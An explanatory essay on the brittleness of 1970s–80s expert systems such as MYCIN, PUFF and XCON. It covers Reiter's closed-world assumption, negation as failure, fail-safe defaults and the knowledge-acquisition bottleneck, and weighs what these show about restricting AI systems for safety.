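# Expert-system brittleness and AI safety through restricted expressivity

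## What expert systems were and what it means to restrict a system for safety

An expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written expert knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to problems in one domain. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies adopted them in the 1980s. Early examples worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements, advised on the treatment of infections, and checked orders for computer equipment. Many of these programs did well on their intended task but badly on anything slightly different. They were also expensive to keep up to date.

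Some current proposals for AI safety also limit what a system can represent, conclude or do, because people can check a limited system more easily than an unlimited one. The history of expert systems might therefore show what problems such limits can cause. However, expert systems were narrow mainly because nobody knew how to build broader ones, and their builders were not trying to make a dangerous technology safe, which seriously weakens the comparison.

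### The parts of an expert system

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, is among the best documented expert systems. It advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections of the blood and for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by MYCIN's builders, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and rules about the domain. The inference engine is a general program that draws conclusions from them and contains no medical knowledge itself.

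The engine also needs a working memory to hold the details of the current case. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* explains that each entry in MYCIN's working memory has an object, an attribute and a value. For example, an entry might record that the identity of organism 1 is *Pseudomonas*. Each entry also has a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

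Physicians supplied MYCIN's rules with the help of a knowledge engineer, someone who understands the program and helps the expert put knowledge into a form the program can use. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, asking the physicians to state everything they knew was useless. Instead, the engineers discussed difficult cases with them, pressed them to justify each decision, and wrote down the resulting fragments as separate rules. By the time of Buchanan's 1981 survey, *Research on Expert Systems*, MYCIN had 450 rules and another 500 to 1,000 individual facts.

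The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records how these parts worked together on a real case, although MYCIN played no role in the patient's treatment. He was a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis. The laboratory had not finished culturing his spinal fluid, and a stained smear of it had shown no organisms, so any choice of drugs had to come before anyone knew the cause. After 34 questions the program printed another: had he acquired the infection in hospital? The user typed WHY instead of answering, and the program displayed the rule behind the question, RULE545. In simplified form it runs:

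> IF the infection is meningitis, and no organisms appeared on the smear, and the infection is bacterial, and the patient has no history of neurosurgery, and the patient is more than 10 days old, and the patient acquired the infection in hospital,
> THEN there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5) or *Staphylococcus* (0.3), among others.

The engine had arrived at this rule by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and working back to the facts that would settle it. The overall goal was to choose a treatment, which required identifying the likely organisms, so the engine retrieved every rule with a conclusion about organisms and tested its conditions. When working memory lacked a fact, the engine tried other rules that might establish it, and generally prompted the user only if those rules failed. The user could also trace this process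 by typing HOW. The condition about age came directly from the answer to question 2. The condition that the infection was bacterial rested on seven other rules, and the last certainty factor the program listed for it was 0.98.

The user then answered yes. MYCIN multiplies the numbers in a rule's conclusion by the certainty of its weakest condition, so *E. coli* went into working memory at 0.74 instead of 0.75. Another rule also pointed to *E. coli*, based on the patient's white blood cell count, and another raised the likelihood of *Pseudomonas* because he had serious burns. The program ended with four organisms to treat, asked about allergies, kidney function and weight, and recommended ampicillin (3.5 grams every four hours) with gentamicin (119 milligrams every eight hours), both calculated for a 70-kilogram man. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it offered gentamicin with penicillin.

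### How good the advice was

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a study that tested the program against physicians, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. Yu was a member of the MYCIN project, and RULE545 bears his name, so the precautions against bias matter. An earlier test on blood infections had no blinding, and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each case, which made the results hard to interpret.

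This time a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. MYCIN received only a written summary of each case. Five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student worked from the same summaries, with any reference books they wanted and no time limit. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

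| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
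| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, ten points below MYCIN. This doesn't establish that the program was better than they were, because only two ratings out of 80 separate it from the best of them, and Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation of their study. Their overall statistical test (p < 0.01) shows that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally well, which is unsurprising because one was a student. But it is fair to say that MYCIN's advice on these cases was about as good as a specialist's. MYCIN also prescribed sparingly. The physicians who had treated the patients covered every treatable cause too, but with several broad-spectrum drugs, often more than the patient needed.

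Even at the highest score, about a third of the ratings were unfavourable, partly because the raters disagreed with one another. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the eight raters prescribed penicillin. The other four would have added a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

All ten patients had meningitis, a subject on which MYCIN's knowledge base was more comprehensive than most physicians' knowledge. The study therefore tested the program on the kind of case its builders meant it to handle, and it used written summaries instead of testing at the bedside. The group had originally intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but *Major Lessons from This Work* records that the group never did and that it retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

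### Brittleness

The failure of expert systems outside their intended scope is usually called brittleness. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not detect their own limitations. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, applied the word to software that fails on problems its builders did not foresee. Together, these uses describe a system that performs well inside its intended scope and poorly just outside it, often without warning.

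Expert systems' failures are harmful mainly because they come without warning. When a user entered a bacterium missing from MYCIN's knowledge base, the program replied "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but hard to misread. In McCarthy's better-known example, the program recommended only an antibiotic for a cholera patient and gave no sign that this advice was bad.

McCarthy was a critic, but people who built expert systems described the same problem. Buchanan, who worked on MYCIN, wrote that such programs contained little knowledge of their own assumptions and gave little guidance about whether a new problem suited them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that success often came from the narrow focus, and that knowledge bases often did not specify their limits. MYCIN did have one safeguard, a message telling the user when too many facts about a patient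 were missing, but this did not help when the record was complete and the patient's main problem lay outside the rules.

### What a designer can restrict

Expressivity is the range of things a language or system can state, compute or do. A restricted architecture limits expressivity so that people can check or guarantee some property of the system. It can limit what the system represents, what it does, or the form its reasoning takes. MYCIN illustrates all three, although its builders were not aiming for safety guarantees.

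MYCIN's rules represented bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, drugs and treatments. McCarthy pointed out that they did not represent doctors, hospitals, illness or death. No variable in a rule could even stand for a patient, so the program never compared two patients' infections, and it would have been hard to modify it to learn from its cases.

MYCIN's actions were even more limited. It printed advice for a physician and could not order or give a drug. A bad rule could mislead the physician, but someone had to act on the recommendation before it could hurt the patient.

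MYCIN's reasoning was restricted to one rule of inference, *modus ponens*: given "if A then B", and given A, conclude B. Applying RULE036, for example, takes one such step. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, the program concludes with a certainty factor of 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN's syntax also allowed only some logical expressions as conditions. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that these restrictions made MYCIN weaker than a general theorem-proving program. They also meant that a conclusion left behind a chain of rules, which the program could print in response to the WHY and HOW commands.

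A designer can impose one of these limits without the others. For example, an email assistant built on a modern language model might have no restrictions on its reasoning but also no function for sending messages. An inspector could then establish that it will never send a message, but this would not show whether its drafts are good.

Limits of this kind usually come with an alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time that a developer or user gives up by choosing the safer system over the less safe one. If the email assistant leaves its user to send fifty messages a day by hand, the time spent sending them is part of the tax.

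### Necessity and choice

Much of MYCIN's narrowness was plainly forced on its builders, so its restrictions were less clearly a choice than the usual account suggests. Buchanan wrote that a domain could not grow too large because the field lacked efficient ways to build and maintain large knowledge bases. The available languages also handled causes, time and space poorly, and he expected expert systems to remain severely constrained until researchers understood how to represent them.

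But Buchanan also noted that a clever programmer could encode anything an expert wanted to say by writing special-purpose code for it. He thought this was not worth doing, because a knowledge base full of such exceptions soon becomes unmanageable. So the builders deliberately gave up some expressivity to keep their systems maintainable.

Expert systems were deliberately designed so that people could inspect their rules. Buchanan counted transparency among the three marks of an expert system, alongside usefulness and high performance, and the MYCIN group listed the ability to explain advice among its conditions for physicians to accept a program at all. The group wanted doctors to trust the program and experts to be able to correct it, and nobody wanted inspectability as a safeguard against a dangerous machine.

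One episode in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* suggests that the restricted form did produce this transparency. The last step of a consultation, choosing the combination of drugs, did not fit into rules, so the group first wrote it as ordinary code. MYCIN therefore could not justify its specific treatment choices the way it justified its diagnoses. William Clancey, a member of the group, later redesigned the step so that an algorithm proposed treatments and rules evaluated them, and he designed both parts to support explanation.

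Readable rules do not by themselves guarantee how a system will behave. A guarantee needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do, and a way to show that the system complies. One way is to use a verifier, a program that checks whether a given program, plan or proof meets the specification. MYCIN had no specification for the quality of its advice and no way to show compliance with one. Its builders considered it impossible to guarantee that rules were correct and complete in a field that depends so much on judgment, and they conceded that their attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory was flawed.

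For safety, it matters which of the expert systems' failures came from restriction itself. One way to sort them is to imagine lifting a restriction and leaving everything else unchanged. MYCIN could not compare two patients because its rules had no variable for a patient, and a richer language would have removed that obstacle. It also had no entry for the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which physicians came to understand only after the program was finished. A richer language would not have helped with that until somebody wrote the new rules. A modern system with the same gap in its language should have the first problem however its designers build the rest of it, but the second should return only where people still have to supply and update the knowledge by hand.

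## How the closed-world assumption treats missing facts

Every knowledge base leaves things out, so its designers must decide how the program should treat a statement that nobody entered and that doesn't follow from anything that was entered. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats a basic statement of this kind as false, whereas under the open-world assumption it treats the statement as unknown. A closed-world program can therefore approve something dangerous only because nobody recorded the danger.

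### Reiter's definition

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, defined the assumption formally. His definition concerns ground atoms, which are single statements about named things, without variables and without "and", "or" or "not". "Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse" is a ground atom. Given a database DB, the rule adds the negation of every ground atom that does not follow from it:

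CWA(DB) = DB ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom and DB ⊬ A}

The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove". The program then answers questions from this enlarged database.

Suppose a timetable covers Vancouver, Toronto and New York. It lists two direct flights, from Vancouver to Toronto and from Toronto to New York. It also contains a rule that if there are direct flights from x to y and from y to z, there is a one-stop route from x to z. The three cities form nine ordered pairs, counting each city paired with itself, so the closed-world assumption adds seven statements of the form "there is no direct flight from x to y". A traveller who asks for a direct flight from Vancouver to New York therefore gets the answer "no", whereas an open-world program would have to answer "unknown". Nobody entered a one-stop route from Vancouver to New York, but it follows from the two flights and the rule, so it stays true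 and the assumption negates only the other eight one-stop routes.

Even this small timetable has fifteen negative facts and only three positive ones. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter pointed out that a real airline could never list all the pairs of cities it does not connect, which is a good reason to leave those facts implicit. He added that a database still needs some explicit negative knowledge to catch bad entries. For example, a rule that no flight ends in the city where it began would expose a mistaken entry from Toronto to Toronto.

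The assumption is justified only if the database is complete. If the clerk did not know whether the airline flew from Vancouver to Chicago and left the entry out, the program would conclude that there was no such flight. Reiter thought that most applications met this condition. That is plausible for a timetable, because the airline itself decides which flights exist. But a medical knowledge base records what people have found out, so a missing entry may only mean that nobody has looked.

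### How the rule can produce a contradiction

Reiter also showed that the assumption can make a consistent database inconsistent. Suppose an airport's database contains only the fact that flight 103 leaves from gate 4 or gate 5. This doesn't prove that the flight leaves from gate 4, so the assumption adds that it does not. For the same reason, it adds that the flight does not leave from gate 5. Together, these additions contradict the original fact. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the database becomes useless.

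Reiter proved that this never happens to a consistent Horn database. A Horn database is a set of clauses (statements joined by "or") in which each clause has at most one part without a "not". The rule "if A and B, then C" qualifies because it is equivalent to "not A, or not B, or C", while "p or q" doesn't because neither part has a "not".

A consistent Horn database stays consistent under the closed-world assumption because all its statements, and all the negations the assumption adds, can be true together. They are all true when every provable ground atom is true and every other ground atom is false. The added negations are true because they deny only atoms that are not provable. A rule such as "if A and B, then C" holds because C is provable whenever A and B are. A purely negative clause such as "not A, or not B" holds because A and B cannot both be provable in a consistent database. The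 same assignment fails for a database whose only statement is "p or q", because neither p nor q is provable, so both are false and the statement is false too.

This consistency requires giving up some expressivity. The airport cannot use a Horn database to record that the flight leaves from one of two gates without specifying which, although a passenger would find that useful. Reiter proved a related result for closed-world databases in general: a program never has to give an answer of the form "either this one or that one".

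### Negation as failure

Reiter's definition depends on whether a proof exists, and a program can't always find out, because its search may never end. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described a more practical rule, under which a program concludes "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The programming language Prolog treats negation this way.

Clark justified the rule by reading each definition in the database as complete. In the timetable, there is a direct flight from x to y *if* x is Vancouver and y is Toronto, or *if* x is Toronto and y is New York. Clark's completion replaces "if" with "if and only if" and adds axioms about which names refer to different things. The completed database then implies, by ordinary logic, that there is no direct flight from Vancouver to New York. Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negations that follow from the completed database.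 In *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, Jaffar et al. (1983) proved the converse for Horn programs: if the negation of a ground atom follows from the completion, the attempt to prove that atom will fail after finitely many steps.

Clark's rule is sometimes more cautious than Reiter's. If a database contains only the rule "p if p", there is no proof of p, so Reiter's assumption adds "not p". But a program searching for a proof will apply the rule forever. The completion, "p if and only if p", doesn't determine whether p is true either, and the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains that a sound procedure should draw no conclusion here.

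Under both rules, a new fact can overturn an old conclusion, whereas in ordinary deduction adding premises never invalidates a proof, a property called monotonicity. If the airline adds a direct flight from Vancouver to New York, the program has to withdraw its earlier "no" and anything based on it. The textbook gives a longer example about a holiday resort. With no information about a beach, the program infers that the resort is away from one. Adding the fact that the resort is on a beach makes the program withdraw this conclusion and infer that guests can swim there. Adding that the beach is in an enclosed bay near a big city makes it withdraw the conclusion about swimming, and adding that the city is in British Columbia makes it restore that conclusion.

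Withdrawing conclusions takes a lot of work. Reiter described a travel-planning program that assumes a customer will set out from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and is then told that the starting point is Los Angeles. To know which parts of the plan to undo, the program must have stored the assumptions behind each conclusion. Anyone inspecting such a system has the same problem, because they must recheck its conclusions after each addition to the knowledge base, even if nobody has changed or deleted anything.

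### What MYCIN did with missing facts

Prolog programs that use negation treat missing facts as false, as do individual rules that test for the absence of a fact. This does not describe expert systems in general. MYCIN, for example, attached degrees of certainty to its conclusions and let the user answer UNKNOWN.

In a consultation that van Melle reproduces, MYCIN asked for the laboratory's identification of an organism and the user typed UNKNOWN. A program using Reiter's assumption could not have proved any identity at that point, so it would have concluded that the organism was not *E. coli*, not *Klebsiella*, and not any other organism on the list. MYCIN instead asked about the organism's staining and shape, and eventually proposed four possible identities. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes another sign that MYCIN distinguished "false" from "unknown". Some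 early rules had an "else" part, which gave a conclusion to draw if the conditions failed. MYCIN used this part only when it had established that the conditions were false, and ignored the rule when it could not determine whether they were true or false.

MYCIN's rule language let a rule's author apply the closed-world assumption to a single condition. It offered several tests of a value's certainty factor, which was 0 when there was no evidence. The table applies three of these tests to the statement that a patient has burns, using illustrative numbers.

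| Evidence that the patient has burns | Certainty factor | SAME (above 0.2) | THOUGHTNOT (below −0.2) | NOTSAME (0.2 or below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence for | 0.8 | succeeds | fails | fails |
| None | 0 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Strong evidence against | −0.8 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

The tests THOUGHTNOT and NOTSAME can both be read as "the patient does not have burns", but THOUGHTNOT requires evidence against burns, whereas NOTSAME succeeds if there is no evidence for them. Whether a missing fact counted against a statement therefore depended on which test the rule's author had picked. Novak's *TMYCIN Expert System Tool*, the manual for a small program modelled on MYCIN's general-purpose successor, makes the same distinction explicit.

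MYCIN's vocabulary was closed. In 1975 it had 65 attributes for describing patients, cultures, organisms and drugs, and many of them accepted only values from a fixed list. Shortliffe explains that when a user typed something else, the program looked for a synonym in its dictionary, then for a spelling mistake, and if both searches failed it displayed some acceptable answers and asked again. A physician whose patient had an unlisted bacterium could only answer UNKNOWN, and MYCIN would then work out which of the listed organisms was most likely. Answering UNKNOWN meant not knowing which listed organism it was, and the physician had no way to rule them all out. Shortliffe himself called it dubious to assume that MYCIN's attributes covered everything of clinical relevance.

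### The cholera case

McCarthy (1984) gave the best-known example of this problem in *Common Sense Knowledge*. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera, in his intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy assumed that the drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because the damage to his intestines would cause him to lose too much fluid.

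McCarthy immediately added that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. An audience member later suggested that, for a patient to be safe, at least two of the program, the physician and the patient needed common sense. McCarthy (1984), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, replied that the physician using MYCIN was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was unclear whether the program needed any as well. The example is therefore weak evidence that MYCIN would have harmed anyone. It also describes no actual patient, and cholera was outside MYCIN's intended scope.

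Reiter's closed-world assumption did not cause the incomplete advice, because MYCIN never concluded that the patient was losing no fluid. It did not predict the effects of treatment at all, so it could not work out that the patient would die before the drug finished working. Letting the user answer UNKNOWN could not help either, because nothing would have led the program to ask about fluids.

A closed vocabulary therefore gives a warning only when the user types something not on the list. If the missing item is something the program should have asked about or recommended, the user types nothing for it to reject. In the cholera case, MYCIN accepted the name of the bacterium, but its treatment advice had a gap.

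### Facts, vocabulary and actions

A designer can close three different things. *Closure of facts* is Reiter's assumption that any unprovable statement is false. *Closure of vocabulary* means that the program can consider only the objects, attributes and values on a fixed list. *Closure of permitted actions* means that the system can do only what its designers have listed, and either lacks or refuses all other actions. The email assistant that cannot send messages has a closed set of actions, and so does an AI agent that commits to a program of actions before it reads untrusted data.

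A system can have a closed vocabulary without treating missing facts as false, and vice versa. MYCIN had a closed vocabulary but treated most missing facts as unknown. An airline's website might treat any flight it doesn't list as nonexistent while letting customers describe their travel plans in any words they like.

Closing a system's facts, vocabulary, or actions leads to different errors. Closing the facts can produce a false statement, such as "there is no flight". Closing the vocabulary can make a true and relevant statement impossible to express. Closing the actions can prevent the system from doing something useful, but it doesn't itself produce false beliefs, so the history of closed-world databases is not, on its own, an argument against limiting what an AI agent may do.

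### When a default "no" is safe

Treating missing facts as false is not always dangerous. Brass (2017), in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, uses the example of a library database that lists a book as available unless a loan is recorded. If a librarian forgets to record a loan, a reader makes a wasted trip to the shelf. The textbook's example of an electrical system similarly treats a circuit breaker as working unless somebody has reported it broken. That is convenient for predicting whether a lamp is lit, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a circuit is safe.

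Whether the assumption is safe depends on what the system does with a negative answer. A hypothetical program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug interactions might search its database for an interaction between two drugs, find none recorded, conclude that they don't interact, and approve the prescription. If the entry is missing because nobody has studied the combination, the program has approved it without evidence that it is safe.

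A program that controls access to a file may check a list of the people allowed to open it. If a user's name is missing, the program infers that the user has no permission and denies access. Like the drug checker, it draws a negative conclusion from a missing entry, but here that conclusion blocks the action.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommends this second arrangement under the name "fail-safe defaults" and credits the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. A system should refuse access by default and grant it only under stated conditions. One reason is that designers of a large system will inevitably give some objects too little thought, and refusing access to those is safer. The other is that mistakes are easier to notice. An error in a system that grants explicit permission tends to shut out someone who should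 have access, and that person soon complains. An error in a system that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

The drug checker could follow the same principle. Its designers would replace the list of known interactions with a list of combinations found to be safe, and the program would refuse everything else. The database would be just as incomplete, but its gaps would now lead to refusals. The program would also block harmless pairs until somebody had assessed them, and a thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs.

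A refusal can also cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves list denying an authorised user access to information as one of three kinds of security violation. A refusal could keep a doctor from an unconscious patient's records, and a blocked prescription could leave an infection untreated. In the cholera case, withholding further treatment was the fatal option, so doing nothing by default would not have protected the patient. A designer who relies on fail-safe defaults has to consider, for each action, what happens to someone who needs it and does not get it.

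### Closing only part of a database

A designer can also declare some predicates complete and leave the others open, which is called partial closure. A predicate is a property or relation, such as "is a direct flight from x to y". Reiter described a limited form of partial closure for hierarchies of categories. If a program knows that Fido is a dog and that dogs are mammals, and nothing in the hierarchy makes dogs reptiles, it concludes that Fido is not a reptile. A designer can apply the closed-world assumption to these categories without applying it to every other predicate in the database. Clark's method also allows partial closure in principle, because each predicate has its own completion, as the textbook's more general section titled *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains.

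A hospital might declare its record of the drugs it has prescribed complete, since it does the prescribing. It should not do the same for the drugs a patient is *taking*, because patients also get medicines elsewhere. Nor should it declare its list of drug interactions complete, so that a checker could report a known interaction, evidence of no interaction, or unknown. The unknown cases could go to a pharmacist.

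One drawback of partial closure is that people must enter negative facts for every predicate left open. In an example from Reiter, a database covers four teachers and three students and records four facts about who teaches whom. If that relation is open, the program cannot identify anyone who does *not* teach a given student until somebody enters the eight negative facts.

Answering questions also becomes harder. Suppose a patient's record says that she is allergic to penicillin or to cephalosporins, another family of antibiotics, but not which. Under full closure, a program can find everyone with either allergy by making a list for each and combining the two, and Reiter proved that this shortcut is valid for any predicates. When both allergies are open, the shortcut misses her because she is not provably on either list, even though she certainly has at least one of the allergies.

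Closing the wrong predicate is worse because there is no contradiction to alert anybody. If the hospital declares only its list of penicillin allergies complete, the program finds no proof that this patient has one and concludes that she does not. Since her record says she is allergic to penicillin or cephalosporins, the program then infers that she must be allergic to cephalosporins, and it might recommend penicillin without any evidence. If the hospital closes only the cephalosporin allergies, the program reaches the opposite conclusion from the same record.

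Partial closure doesn't remove every contradiction either. Both airport gates fall under one predicate, "flight 103 leaves from gate x", and closing that predicate alone is enough to contradict the database. McCarthy's own method, circumscription, avoids this contradiction. As he describes it, circumscription assumes that a chosen property applies to as few things as the known facts allow. The facts require at least one gate for flight 103, so the program would conclude that the flight leaves from exactly one of the two, without choosing between them.

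All of these methods depend on someone who can say which parts of the database are complete, and a declaration of completeness can go out of date. A hospital's list of drug interactions might cover every approved drug when a pharmacist signs it off, but become incomplete when the next drug is approved. If nobody withdraws the declaration, the program will report that the new drug has no interactions.

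## The cost of acquiring and maintaining expert knowledge

Getting expert knowledge into a formal knowledge base and keeping it current is slow and expensive, a problem known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. A knowledge base that was complete last year may have gaps today, and someone has to notice them and write new rules. The history of expert systems helps to show whether this bottleneck came from restricted languages or from people having to supply the knowledge.

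Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford had built MYCIN, called acquiring domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building practical AI programs in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977).

### From cases to rules

The group's lung-disease program, PUFF, is a good example of this work. Patients at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco breathed into an instrument, and PUFF interpreted the measurements. The engineers chose 100 cases that covered the range of diseases and worked through them with a specialist. They wrote what they learned as if-then rules and ran the rules on more cases. One rule is roughly that if a patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways, poor transfer of gas into the blood, and two high readings for lung volume, there is strong evidence (0.9) of emphysema.

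Some of the results surprised or frustrated the specialist. The rules had gaps and inconsistencies, and sometimes they led logically to a wrong diagnosis. The engineers and the specialist then had to find the exception the rules had missed, revise the rules, and test them again. They ended up with 55 rules. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match was required.

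Building the 55-rule program took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering, partly because the group reused MYCIN's inference engine. Knowledge acquisition was therefore not a severe bottleneck for a small program in a narrow field. But 55 rules in 20 weeks is fewer than three a week, and at that rate one engineer would need more than 40 years to build a base of 6,000 rules.

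Feigenbaum's group tried to speed up knowledge acquisition with TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN that automated part of revising its rules. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS led the expert back through the chain of rules to the step that had gone wrong, helped the expert correct or add a rule, and reran the consultation.

META-DENDRAL learned rules from data. It started with measurements of known molecules from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments. It generated very general possible rules about which bonds break, made them more specific, and kept those that the measurements supported. It then removed redundant rules and refined those that conflicted with the evidence. In some tests it recreated rules that the group had previously obtained from chemists. It also found rules for a family of ringed molecules that chemists had not fully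 worked out, and a major chemistry journal published them.

META-DENDRAL's rules had the same form as the hand-written ones, so its success suggests that the rule language was not the reason acquiring knowledge was slow. However, mass spectrometry provided plenty of measurements to learn from, and many fields had no comparable data.

### Why experts could not just write the rules down

Much expert knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to state it. Feigenbaum wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". No textbook contained PUFF's rules, for example. Feigenbaum thought a second person could uncover such knowledge, but only by working through many specific problems with the expert. This is slow because each case tends to reveal only the knowledge needed for it, and an exception may stay hidden until a case involves it.

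Experts can also be wrong about whether they have explained everything they know about a task. In the late 1970s John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was writing an expert system to configure computers. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that the experts swore they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the task, so he wrote those parts as ordinary code instead of rules. The experts had left things out, and he later replaced the code with about 25 rules.

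Written procedures have exceptions too. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) describes an early attempt to encode an oil company's procedures manual, for which rules with exceptions were the most natural form.

Disagreement among experts adds another step. The specialists who rated MYCIN's advice split evenly over one patient's prescription. An engineer writing a rule for that case would have had to choose a side, get the specialists to agree, or record both opinions. Feigenbaum listed gaining consensus among experts as a general concern of knowledge engineers, and suggested that it might be more valuable than the program. He didn't report how long it took, so the evidence that disagreement slowed the work is weaker than the evidence about tacit knowledge.

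### Configuring computers with XCON

McDermott's program, R1, became the best-known case of the maintenance problem. He wrote it for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which called it XCON. DEC let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most orders were unique. Some orders included parts that would not work together, and about 20% lacked necessary parts. Technical editors had to check each order and draw diagrams for the people assembling the machine. DEC had tried several times to automate this work with conventional programs and failed.

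McDermott (1980) describes R1 as it stood in June 1980. It handled one model, the VAX-11/780. DEC supported 420 components for that model, and a typical order had about 90. Of R1's 772 rules, 480 were about configuration, and the others contained more general knowledge that the program needed to use the configuration rules.

XCON worked forward from the order, whereas MYCIN worked backward from a goal. Each rule described a situation in a partly configured machine and a way to extend it. In simplified form, one of them runs:

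> IF the program is assigning devices to controllers, and a disk drive with two ports is unassigned, and two suitable controllers have no devices,
> THEN assign the drive to both controllers, and record that they are linked and that each supports one device.

The program found a rule whose conditions held, applied it, and looked for the next one. In a test on 50 orders, it applied an average of 1,056 rules per order. It almost never had to undo a step, because the rules usually contained enough knowledge to choose correctly the first time. Only when putting certain modules in sequence did it sometimes have to try several arrangements.

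### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott started in December 1978 with a few days of instruction at DEC and two manuals. After about three person-months he had a prototype that could configure simple orders. It made mistakes on harder orders, and from these he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. But the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task, so the program tripled in size.

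Later figures come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, who worked at DEC, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 772 | Original version | McDermott |
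| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten version | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities and missing knowledge added | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC's own staff take over maintenance | Polit |
| Mid-1980s | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 systems made in the United States | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Successor under development | Soloway and colleagues |

The two figures for June 1980 differ because McDermott's team had rewritten the program in a newer version of its rule language. The rewrite took four person-months, removed about 300 rules and added 50. The newer language could match just part of a component's description, which made about 50 of the old rules unnecessary. Another 100 needlessly tested whether the program had finished a subtask. The team eliminated the remaining 150 by removing duplication, simplifying methods, and replacing groups of special rules with general ones. The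 richer language therefore accounted for some of the reduction, but most of it came from tidying up rules that McDermott had added one at a time.

The first version that DEC could use took less than one person-year to build. DEC then set up a group of 12 people to look after the program, five of whom maintained and extended the rules. Each of the five needed about three months to become proficient in the language. Polit said the group needed about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over maintenance. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system would soon become obsolete without updates.

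Of the 350 rules added to XCON between June and December 1980, only about 100 supplied knowledge that users had reported missing. The other 250 gave the program new abilities. For example, XCON originally added any parts missing from an order, as McDermott had intended. But the factory wanted to assemble what it could while staff asked the customer about the rest, a requirement that even a perfect account of how VAX computers fit together would not have included. The team therefore made the program configure such orders a second time without adding anything.

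### Accuracy and savings

Late in 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC's staff expected the program would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But between May and December 1980, users filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

McDermott divides these problems fairly evenly among five causes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in entering the order, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three are faults in the program's knowledge, which suggests that such faults affected about 24% of orders. The earlier test had the same rate, 12 mistakes in 50 orders, even though McDermott had since fixed every mistake the experts found. Orders had become more complex in the meantime, and he also pointed out that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

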